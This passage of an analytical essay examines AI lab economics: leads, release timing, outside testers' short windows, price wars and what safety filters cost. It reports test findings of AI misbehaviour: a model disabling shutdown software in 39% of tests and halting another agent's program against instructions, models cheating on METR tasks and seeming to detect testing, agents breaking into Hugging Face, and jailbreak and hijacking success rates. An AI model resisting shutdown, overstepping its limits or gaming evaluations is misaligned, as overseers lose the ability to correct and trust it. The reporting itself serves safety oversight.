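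They support this claim with the history of six industries that needed heavy investment, including railroads, electricity and aviation. In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep only 2–4% of their revenue as profit. Cloud computing and advanced chipmaking avoided this outcome because cloud companies made it costly for customers to leave and the chipmaker TSMC came close to a monopoly.

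Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge another interpretation of this history. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railroads, power companies and phone companies couldn't keep more of the value they created. If so, unregulated AI labs might keep more of the value they create.

Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to protect their margins by selling products that customers find hard to leave. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more this way for decades. An AI agent that works with every team in a company would pick up unwritten knowledge, which the company would lose if it replaced the agent. Users also become attached to a model's personality. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Where customers can't judge the quality of the work, as with much legal or consulting advice, they tend to stay with a supplier they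 trust.

The labs may not be able to keep customers from switching. OpenAI's store for customized chatbots did little to hold customers, and Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already pay for. Large customers can also protect themselves. Watkins advises them to limit contracts for commodity AI to 12 months and to insist on being able to take their prompts, workflows and test data with them.

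If AI labs succeed in locking in customers, their models could become interchangeable while their products do not. Firms would then benefit from signing up customers before competitors do, so even a firm that expects no technical lead to last would have a reason to hurry. That pressure might ease once customers are locked in, because a firm would lose fewer of them by delaying a release.

### How AI research could reopen the gap

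The evidence that leading models are converging comes from a period when copying advances was much cheaper than discovering them. Self-improving AI could change that, and the OECD lists it as one possible source of a lasting lead.

Whether a lead grows depends on how much AI speeds up each lab and how much effort copying saves. Suppose the leader's newest model doubles the speed of its research, while a follower's older model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a year, the leader does 24 months of work at the old pace and the follower does 18. If copying a result takes two-thirds of the effort of discovering it, the follower can cover 27 months of the leader's progress in that year, and the lead shrinks by three months. If the leader keeps its methods secret and copying takes nine-tenths of the effort, the follower covers only 20 months, and the lead grows by four. The leader's AI advantage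 may then grow too, which would widen the lead faster.

Some recent evidence is consistent with such a breakaway. Watkins cites METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but closer to every four months for models released since 2023. AI assistance could be part of the reason for the faster growth, but so could larger budgets. Access to computing may also matter more once AI agents do the research, because a lab with more chips can run more agents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. Chinese companies have copied leading models despite such shortages, but they might struggle to match a lab that runs huge numbers of automated researchers.

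Current models still fall short as general-purpose researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. This is useful evidence that AI won't soon take over all research work, but the tasks include designing graphics and drafting short articles. A model could do poorly at those and still be very good at running training experiments, where a computer can check many of the results.

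The short public lag is also evidence against a breakaway. Watkins suggests that a gap of 18 months or more would indicate that progress at the frontier was compounding, but most estimates put the gap at three to seven months. Narayanan and Kapur add that many investors and policymakers can't risk relying on runaway self-improvement. That is a good reason to plan for a world without it, but it doesn't make runaway self-improvement less likely.

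However, the lag between labs' public models and open models might not reveal the early stages of one lab pulling ahead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lab whose best model was speeding up its research would have a strong reason not to release it, since competitors could then use it to speed up their own research and distill it. The lab's public models could stay three months ahead of open ones while its private lead grew.

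## Does a model's short commercial life push releases out early?

If followers are three to seven months behind, the company with the best model has about that long to sell something nobody else offers. An extra month of testing may shorten that period by a month. How much money the company loses from the delay depends on why the model loses its value.

### How a model loses its value

A rival can shorten a model's commercial life by matching it. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. By June, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed nearly as well at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's API price by 80%, according to 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*.

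Distilled copies can also take customers from the original model. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Claude to train its Kimi K3 model, which Moonshot denied. A copy isn't necessarily cheaper than the original, though. K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Sonnet's standard price.

Companies make their own models obsolete too. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, from August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion over those months and spent about $4 billion on running its models. That left a gross profit of $2 billion, less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Some of that research also went into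 later models, so GPT-5's profit didn't have to cover all of it. Still, Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly.

GPT-5's short commercial life has been attributed to competition, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within about three months. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman responded in December by declaring an internal "Code Red" and moving resources away from planned products. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

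### How long models last

Epoch AI tracked which model led its Capabilities Index, an average of more than 50 benchmarks, from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that have led since stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, however small the difference, so clear leads last somewhat longer. Turnover was similar on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. 心怡 reports that its top model changed 21 times in 39 months and that the longest stay in first place was five months. The OECD, which also took price into account, found that models stayed at the frontier for only a few months.

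After a model loses first place, its developer can still charge a premium for it until a similar model is available cheaply. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have recently taken about four months to catch up. In another Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The largest American labs are also replacing their models faster. The table gives the average time between releases, with each gap counted in the year it ended.

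| Company | Models compared | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Main models from o3 to GPT-6 Astra | 80 days | 53 days |
| Anthropic | Opus models from 4 to 5.5 | 93 days | 60 days |
| Google | Pro models from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 | 154 days | 93 days |

Each of Google's figures comes from a single gap between releases, and choosing different models would change all the averages. Meta also sped up, releasing Muse Spark a year after Llama 4 and Muse Wonder only about six months later.

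DeepSeek, the low-price seller, released five models between late March and early December 2025, but then took 144 days to follow V3.2 with V4. A company with thin margins has at least as much reason as OpenAI to worry about depreciation, so the slowdown is some evidence against the idea that depreciation alone sets the pace of releases. A shortage of chips could explain the wait.

Frequent releases can still be adequately tested, because a small advance in capability may need fewer new tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risks the company had already assessed.

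### What a month of testing costs

Suppose a finished model will earn $250 million a month until rivals match it on a fixed date, and nothing afterward. If that date is six months away, the model can earn $1.5 billion, and a month of extra testing costs a sixth of that. If the date is two years away, the model can earn $6 billion, and a month of extra testing costs only a twenty-fourth of that.

A month's delay loses the company $250 million on either model, so it isn't obvious why the short-lived one should get less testing. One possible reason is that the company also has to recover its development costs. If those were $1.2 billion, the delay would cut the profit on the short-lived model from $300 million to $50 million, which could alarm investors. On the long-lived model, it would cut the profit from $4.8 billion to $4.55 billion.

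The benefits of testing also last only as long as the model does. Suppose an extra month of testing would catch faults that drive customers away, raising a model's earnings by 5%. That would add about $288 million over the long-lived model's remaining 23 months, which is more than the delay costs, but only $63 million over the short-lived model's remaining five months.

These calculations assume that the matching date doesn't move. That is roughly true when a rival is developing its own model at its own pace, as Google was with Gemini 3 Pro. But rivals can't distill a model until they can use it, so copying mostly starts at release. If they need six months from release to copy a model, delaying the release by a month also delays the matching date by a month, and the company still gets six months of sales. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the delay then costs about $15 million instead of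 $250 million. A company therefore has much less reason to hurry when rivals copy its model quickly than when a close rival is developing its own.

### What being first is worth

A short commercial life also shrinks the reward for being first. Suppose a month's delay would let a rival launch first and take all the sales until the matching date. The company would lose $6 billion if that date was two years away, but only $1.5 billion if it was six months away.

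Qi models this contest with two firms that each choose when to release. Waiting makes a model better and safer, but the first firm to release gets a share α of the market and the other gets 1 − α. A firm with no rival would release at time T, when the gain from further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in earnings. With a rival, each firm is tempted to go slightly earlier than the other. The release date moves forward until leading is worth no more than following later with a better model, which happens at a time t where

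e^(−rt) × q(t) × α = e^(−rT) × q(T) × (1 − α)

Here r is the discount rate and q is the model's quality, which also determines what customers will pay. In Qi's example, quality rises quickly at first and then levels off. If firms discount by 1% a month and close about a tenth of the remaining gap to perfect quality each month, a lone firm releases after 24 months. Two firms release after about 14 months if the first to release gets 52% of the market, 7 months if it gets 60%, and 2 months if it gets 80%.

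If models become interchangeable, α should fall, and firms should wait longer. But with these numbers, even a 52% share for the first firm cuts development time by two-fifths, so the rush would end only if the first firm's advantage almost completely disappeared. Qi's model probably overstates the rush where leads are short, because it assumes the first firm keeps its larger share forever. It also assumes that further development always makes an AI model safer, although a more capable one can be more dangerous.

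### How long outside testers get

Companies seldom disclose how long their own staff tested a model, but there are some figures for outside evaluators such as METR, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model for the research and checked some of the results by hand.

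| Model | Release | Evaluators' access or testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months (outside red-teamers) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week (METR) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days to three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (AISI) |
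| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

The two figures behind OpenAI's apparent drop from 2.5 months to seven days aren't comparable. miclchen inferred the GPT-4o figure from the dates of a red-teaming program that began while the model was still in training. METR had only six days to test o1-preview in September 2024. From 2025 on, the times vary without a clear trend. Only GPT-5 reached 20 business days, the period given as appropriate for most such evaluations in the European Union's code of practice.

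Opus 4.6 had the shortest testing time. Apollo Research, another evaluator, also had access but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and the two models are 0.3 points apart on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. With a rival that close, a delay would have been expensive, but no public evidence shows that this is why the testing was short.

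The testing of GPT-5.5 suggests that the launch date isn't the only limit on how long outside testers get. SecureBio tested early versions from April 2 to April 9, two weeks before the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners with early access. OpenAI might have given SecureBio more time without moving the launch, but it would then have had less time to fix whatever SecureBio found.

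According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. In July, some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks for testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often had to share one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

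Longer access wouldn't solve every problem either. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The length of task the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number. It also wrote that ordinary pre-release testing can't show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to internal systems.

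Some safety reports come out after the model does. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates the company's report on sabotage risk to February 10, five days after the launch. Meta dated its report on the first Muse Spark 20 days after the model's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on launch day, September 3, but six days later the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the company's reasoning until people are already using the model, though the testing itself may have been done before launch.

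### Releases on the same day

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other, and both companies cut prices. Earlier that month, both chief executives had called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, notes that none of the three was a frontier model, so the releases didn't strictly contradict those calls. Anthropic said it had put Opus 5.5 through its most rigorous alignment testing yet and that outside groups had evaluated the model.

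On the same day, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Earlier access could allow more testing without delaying a launch, but OpenAI didn't name any partners or say what access they would get.

Qi's model predicts that release dates will cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in August 2025, February 2026 and September 2026. Each company had about 13 release dates between August 5, 2025, and September 22, 2026. If they had chosen weekdays at random, they would have shared 0.6 dates on average instead of three. This is only suggestive, because the period begins and ends with a shared date and companies may prefer certain days of the week.

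A company might cut testing short to avoid launching second. Or it might hold back a finished model until a rival's launch to compete for attention, in which case no testing is lost. Release dates alone can't show which happened.

### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the model. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mantell and Stewart report that partners used the model to find and fix bugs before a public release.

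Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It scores 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on April 23. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic let OpenAI lead the public market for nearly seven weeks, as long as a typical lead. That is good evidence that a company can tolerate a delay when it sees a serious danger. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as too few chips to serve a large model to everyone.

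OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before any internal use, and access was then limited for a period before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI did this before launch even though Astra wasn't clearly ahead of its rivals. Willison noted that at launch it scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index. However, OpenAI tightened its rules only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

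A restricted release doesn't always come with more outside testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on September 1, but didn't give it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations did get access, and UK officials feared a turn toward protectionism, so politics seems a likelier explanation than hurry. AISI could still test the model after launch, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that this would be too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before release.

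### Depreciation or the prize

Depreciation seems to explain the timing of public releases better than belief in a decisive prize does. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 soon after a rival overtook it. The models launched on September 22 were cheaper versions of existing ones, so a week's delay could hardly have lost either company a decisive lead.

Belief in a prize may better explain how much companies spend. OpenAI's $5 billion of research before GPT-5 makes sense if later models will earn far more, though expecting large ordinary profits would justify it too. The two motives also reinforce each other. A company chasing the prize raises money for its next model partly by showing investors that sales are growing, so it has to worry about losing customers this month even if its real goal is years away.

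Companies' behavior before launch would help distinguish the two motives. A company racing for a decisive lead would hurry to use each new model in its own research, and could delay the public launch to keep rivals from copying it. A company worried about depreciation would hurry the launch. The race for a decisive lead is the more likely cause if companies are cutting the tests they run before internal use while finished models wait months for release. Depreciation is more likely if they are mainly cutting the last weeks before a launch. The difference matters for safety because a dangerous model could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face incident that public release is no longer the important barrier.

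Outsiders rarely learn these dates. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a rule that would record some of them. Developers would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The same minimum would apply to every developer of sufficiently capable models, so a company would lose less ground to its rivals by waiting.

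Qi warns that a compulsory wait before public release can backfire if firms have to stop improving a model when the wait begins. In the example where the first firm gets 60% of the market, a two-month wait would lead both firms to stop improving their models after five months instead of seven and release them on the same date as before. But Qi doesn't account for what the firms might learn from testing during those two months.

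## Do low prices squeeze spending on safeguards?

A company pays for pre-release testing once, but for filters and monitoring as long as a model is in service. Whether low prices threaten these ongoing safeguards depends on the seller's profit margin.

Suppose processing a batch of tokens costs a seller 40 cents, and a safety filter would add 2 cents. If the batch sells for $1.00, the filter would take about 3% of the seller's 60-cent margin. If competition has pushed the price down to 42 cents, the filter would take the entire 2-cent margin.

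The seller in the cheap market could raise its price to 44 cents, but customers who see the models as interchangeable would leave for a rival without a filter. A rule that makes every seller run the filter solves this problem. Each seller's cost rises to 42 cents, the price rises to about 44 cents, and each seller keeps its 2-cent margin. Customers pay about 5% more. If they buy 5% less, each seller loses 5% of its profit instead of all of it.

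Such a rule would need inspectors, especially where margins are thin. A seller that secretly switched off its filter would double its margin in the cheap market, from 2 cents to 4, but would raise it by only about 3% in the expensive one. The rule would also have to apply to foreign sellers, or customers could buy from them instead.

### China's price war

In May 2024 DeepSeek cut its API price to a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, advertised its Doubao model as 99.3% cheaper than the industry norm, Alibaba cut prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. All of this happened within about two weeks, according to 心怡.

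The large Chinese companies could afford to sell below cost because cheap models brought customers to their cloud businesses. Startups had no such income, and for many of them, matching those prices meant charging less than they spent on running a model. In January 2025 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models, and its team joined Alibaba Cloud.

A startup that is already losing money will lose more if it adds a filter, and will run out of money sooner. A cloud company that gives models away to attract customers can pay for the filter from its larger business, which it also wants to protect from scandal. A seller may therefore have money for safeguards even when its prices are near zero.

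Prices rose again once weaker sellers had left. In one survey of 17 suppliers, more than 70% were charging more by August 2025, and DeepSeek had raised its output price by 50%. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) raised its API prices by 67% to 100% when it released GLM-5 in February 2026. DeepSeek kept its basic model cheap but in July began charging double for its best model at busy times. If low prices had been the main reason for weak safeguards in China, the safeguards should have improved as prices recovered.

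### The American price war

OpenAI began the American round when it previewed its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026. Willison quotes the company as saying that the mid-range model, Terra, was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Google released cheaper Gemini models in July, while Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with a more capable model at the same price, as 李 reports.

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model, Luna, by 80% and the price of Terra by 20%, but kept the price of its flagship, Sol, the same. Price cuts often come months after a launch, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that this one came after three weeks.

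In September, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.7 and promoted it as good value, but Mills writes that new rivals, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, wiped out much of its price advantage within 24 hours. By then, the price of OpenAI's smallest model had fallen by at least 90% in under three months.

| OpenAI's smallest model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
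| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from July 30 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna from September 22 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

At that price Luna undercut DeepSeek, the best-known low-price seller. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens for V4.1 Flash and 4 yuan (about 57 cents) per million output tokens, and twice as much at busy times, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek was still far cheaper for text that its system had recently processed and stored, and V4.1 Flash was the more capable model.

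### Savings or thinner margins

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to greater efficiency. Rewritten low-level software helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%, and a series of experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient.

Those savings could easily cover Terra's 20% price cut, but they are far too small to explain Luna's 80% cut. If both gains applied to Luna in full and didn't overlap, its running cost fell by about 30%.

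Suppose OpenAI spent 20 cents running Luna for every dollar of sales at launch. After the cut, the same tokens would cost 14 cents to run and sell for 20 cents. The margin would fall from 80 cents to 6, and OpenAI would have to sell about 13 times as many tokens to make the same gross profit. If running them had cost more than about 29 cents at launch, OpenAI would now lose money on each sale.

OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify, but it told Reuters that efficiency gains only partly enabled the lower prices (*OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*, 2026). Most of Luna's price cut therefore probably came out of OpenAI's margin. The remaining margin isn't necessarily thin, because a price that OpenAI could cut by 80% after three weeks may have been far above cost.

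It is harder to tell where the money for the September price cuts came from. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were passing savings on to customers. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Nolan and a colleague that the price war was reducing the labs' ability to profit. DeepSeek priced V4.1 Flash 74% below its predecessor that same month. Jefferies, as 李 reports, estimated that the model's new design reduced its need for fast memory by about a quarter and for storage by about an eighth. These savings are much smaller than the price cut, but memory is only one of the costs of running a model.

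Selling more can make up for thinner margins, but it helps more with fixed safety costs than with those that rise with each batch. A company that spends $10 million on testing a model can recover the money from 17 million batches at a margin of 60 cents, or from 500 million batches at 2 cents. Higher sales don't help it pay for a filter in the same way, because every extra batch also has to go through the filter. As long as sales keep growing, a long price war should therefore squeeze spending on safeguards that run on every batch more than spending on pre-release tests.

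Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a cheaper model can come with stronger safeguards. It costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5, but Anthropic launched it with a level of protection against cyberattacks, biological misuse and dangerous AI development that it had previously reserved for the more advanced Fable 5.1. However, Anthropic appears to charge well above its running costs, so this example is weak evidence about sellers with only 2 cents to spare.

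### What a filter costs

Anthropic has published the computing requirements of its classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

In the example above, a filter that adds 23.7% to the 40-cent cost of a batch would add about 9.5 cents. That would take 16% of the margin from a seller charging $1.00, and a seller charging 42 cents would lose 7.5 cents on every batch. A filter this expensive would be very hard to keep in a price war.

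A later version costs far less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a check that uses little computing to screen all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1%, or 0.4 cents in the example. This is still a fifth of a 2-cent margin, but a seller could recover it by raising its price by 1%, which few customers would notice.

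Safeguards may add a higher percentage to the cost of running a small model. A separate classifier that adds 1% to the cost of running a large model would add 10% to the cost of one that is a tenth as expensive to run. Part of Anthropic's newer system avoids this by reading signals from the main model's calculations, which cost less in a smaller model. A company that hosts an open-weight model could build a similar check, because it has the weights.

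Neither figure includes the salaries of people who investigate suspicious accounts, which can be a larger burden. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the October version of V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a platform where developers compare and use models. At 20 cents per million tokens, that would bring in about $6.7 million, or about $336,000 in profit at a 5% margin. A team of 50 investigators who each cost $200,000 a year would cost about $192,000 a week, more than half of that profit. At a 50% margin, the same team would take less than 6% of the profit.

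Low prices therefore threaten some safeguards more than others. A seller with thin margins can probably afford an efficient filter but might have trouble paying for enough people to follow up on what the filter flags.

### Many sellers of the same model

Hosts, the companies that run open-weight models for customers, are closer to Bertrand's textbook case than frontier labs are. Many of them offer the same model, so they compete on price, speed and reliability. They also don't have to recover the cost of training it.

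A host can lower its costs by fitting more requests onto each chip or by compressing the model. For example, it can store each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the model needs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to customers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says the center checked for lost performance by reproducing Z.ai's scores on a science test and a math test. Neither that check nor a comparison of prices and speeds would reveal whether compression had made the model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

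The companies involved split responsibility for safeguards. The developer decides what the model learns to refuse and how much to test it before release. The host decides whether to filter requests, keep records and close suspicious accounts. A customer that runs the model on its own computers has to do all of this itself, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

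Each company has a reason to leave safeguards to someone else. The developer can't see the requests that a host receives and may earn nothing from them. The host didn't train the model and may know little about what it can do. If customers use routing software that picks the cheapest host, a host that adds a 2-cent filter will lose business to one that doesn't.

Careful hosts also can't do much to prevent misuse on their own. If nine hosts out of ten block requests for malicious code, a criminal can use the tenth. The nine are then paying for filters that delay the criminal only as long as it takes to switch hosts. Filters would do more good if every host had to run them, although anyone with enough chips could still download the model and run it themselves.

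### Tests of low-price models

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

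The announcement came with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was hardly neutral. Still, only a large bias could turn a small difference into 94% against 8%.

The design of the test accounts for some of the gap. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is the right way to test what someone could do with a downloaded copy, but it leaves out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* (Guo et al., 2025) rated the safety of the bare R1 model as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and higher when the company's risk controls were running.

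By mid-2026 the results for Chinese models were more mixed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 malicious requests about hacking, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

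GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. None of 31 publicly known attacks took over an agent built on it. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open models but easier than closed American ones.

Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding scores but reported no results for safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability. The cost of running such tests can't be the reason. Trying 30 requests with each of 30 jailbreaks takes 900 prompts, which would cost $27 at 2,000 tokens per prompt and $15 per million tokens. Writing good questions and paying experts to judge the answers costs more, but Z.ai could probably afford it, since CAISI put the company's market value at about $65 billion.

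The most recent test of a DeepSeek model came from Fangcun AI, a Chinese group that received no money or special access from the company. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public API. According to AsiaOne, the model did better than earlier V4 versions in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2%. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

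DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to AsiaOne's request for comment. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

Z.ai has changed its approach more visibly. When it announced GLM-5.3, it said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, limited sensitive hacking features to approved security partners, and delayed releasing the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay.

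The new model was also more dangerous. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai may therefore have taken extra care because of the greater danger rather than because of higher prices.

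### Whether price explains the results

These tests show real weaknesses in several low-price models, but they are poor evidence that low prices caused those weaknesses. DeepSeek's models looked least safe in CAISI's 2025 comparison, yet one of the American models cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

The price comparison had shifted by the spring of 2026, when CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI reported only on capability and cost, so the evaluation doesn't show whether safeguards had changed along with the price.

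Moonshot's Kimi K3 is another case that low prices don't easily explain. It cost as much as Claude Sonnet at launch, but when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

What a model learns to refuse also depends mainly on training, which a developer pays for once. In the two-cent example, the pressure is on spending for filters and monitoring, which most of these tests left out. A more direct test would send the same dangerous requests to the same companies' hosted services before and after a large price cut. If low prices reduce spending on safeguards, more requests should get through after the cut, with the largest increase at companies that have no other business to cover their losses.

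### Airlines after deregulation

Airlines have a much longer record of competing on price with thin margins. Until 1978 the US government controlled airline fares and decided which airlines could fly each route. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out those controls and exposed airlines to much stronger price competition.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that lower profits went together with higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents, especially at smaller airlines. This is better evidence for the squeeze than the tests of Chinese models, because it compares safety with profits rather than with prices. Most of her data come from before deregulation, so the link doesn't depend on open price competition.

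Yet flying as a whole kept getting safer after 1978, as Rose described in *Fear of Flying?* (1992). The two findings are compatible. Suppose better aircraft and navigation halve every airline's accident rate, from four per million flights to two, while financial trouble raises an airline's rate by a tenth. A struggling airline then has 2.2 accidents per million flights, which is more than a profitable airline has but far fewer than any airline had before.

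Deregulation also left safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration still set standards for maintenance, pilot training and crews' working hours. Neither an airline in a fare war nor its rivals could legally save money by skipping a required inspection. A binding rule protects sellers in the two-cent example in the same way, but few companies that host AI models work under anything like it.

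Airlines also have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes. A crash kills customers and crew, destroys an expensive aircraft, and puts the airline's name in the news within hours. If someone uses a hosted model to plan an attack, the victims are probably not the host's customers, and investigators may never learn which model helped. An AI company with thin margins would therefore have more reason than an airline to cut safeguards, and it would be less likely to get caught.

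## Do cloud companies that sell every model ease the race or feed it?

The largest sellers of AI models have wide margins. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). That is 39 cents per dollar of sales, so AWS could easily pay for filters and for people to investigate misuse. It also has little need to own the best model, because it sells models from nearly every developer.

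Customers of Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry can use models from many makers through one service and one contract. Google sells Anthropic's Claude alongside its own Gemini models on its cloud platform. Between late July and late October, Amazon added new models from OpenAI and Anthropic to Bedrock, along with Grok 4.7 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Microsoft (2026) said on its July 2026 earnings call that Foundry's catalog had over 11,000 models and that the number of customers building with models from more than one maker had grown fivefold since January.

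### Why a cloud company likes cheap models

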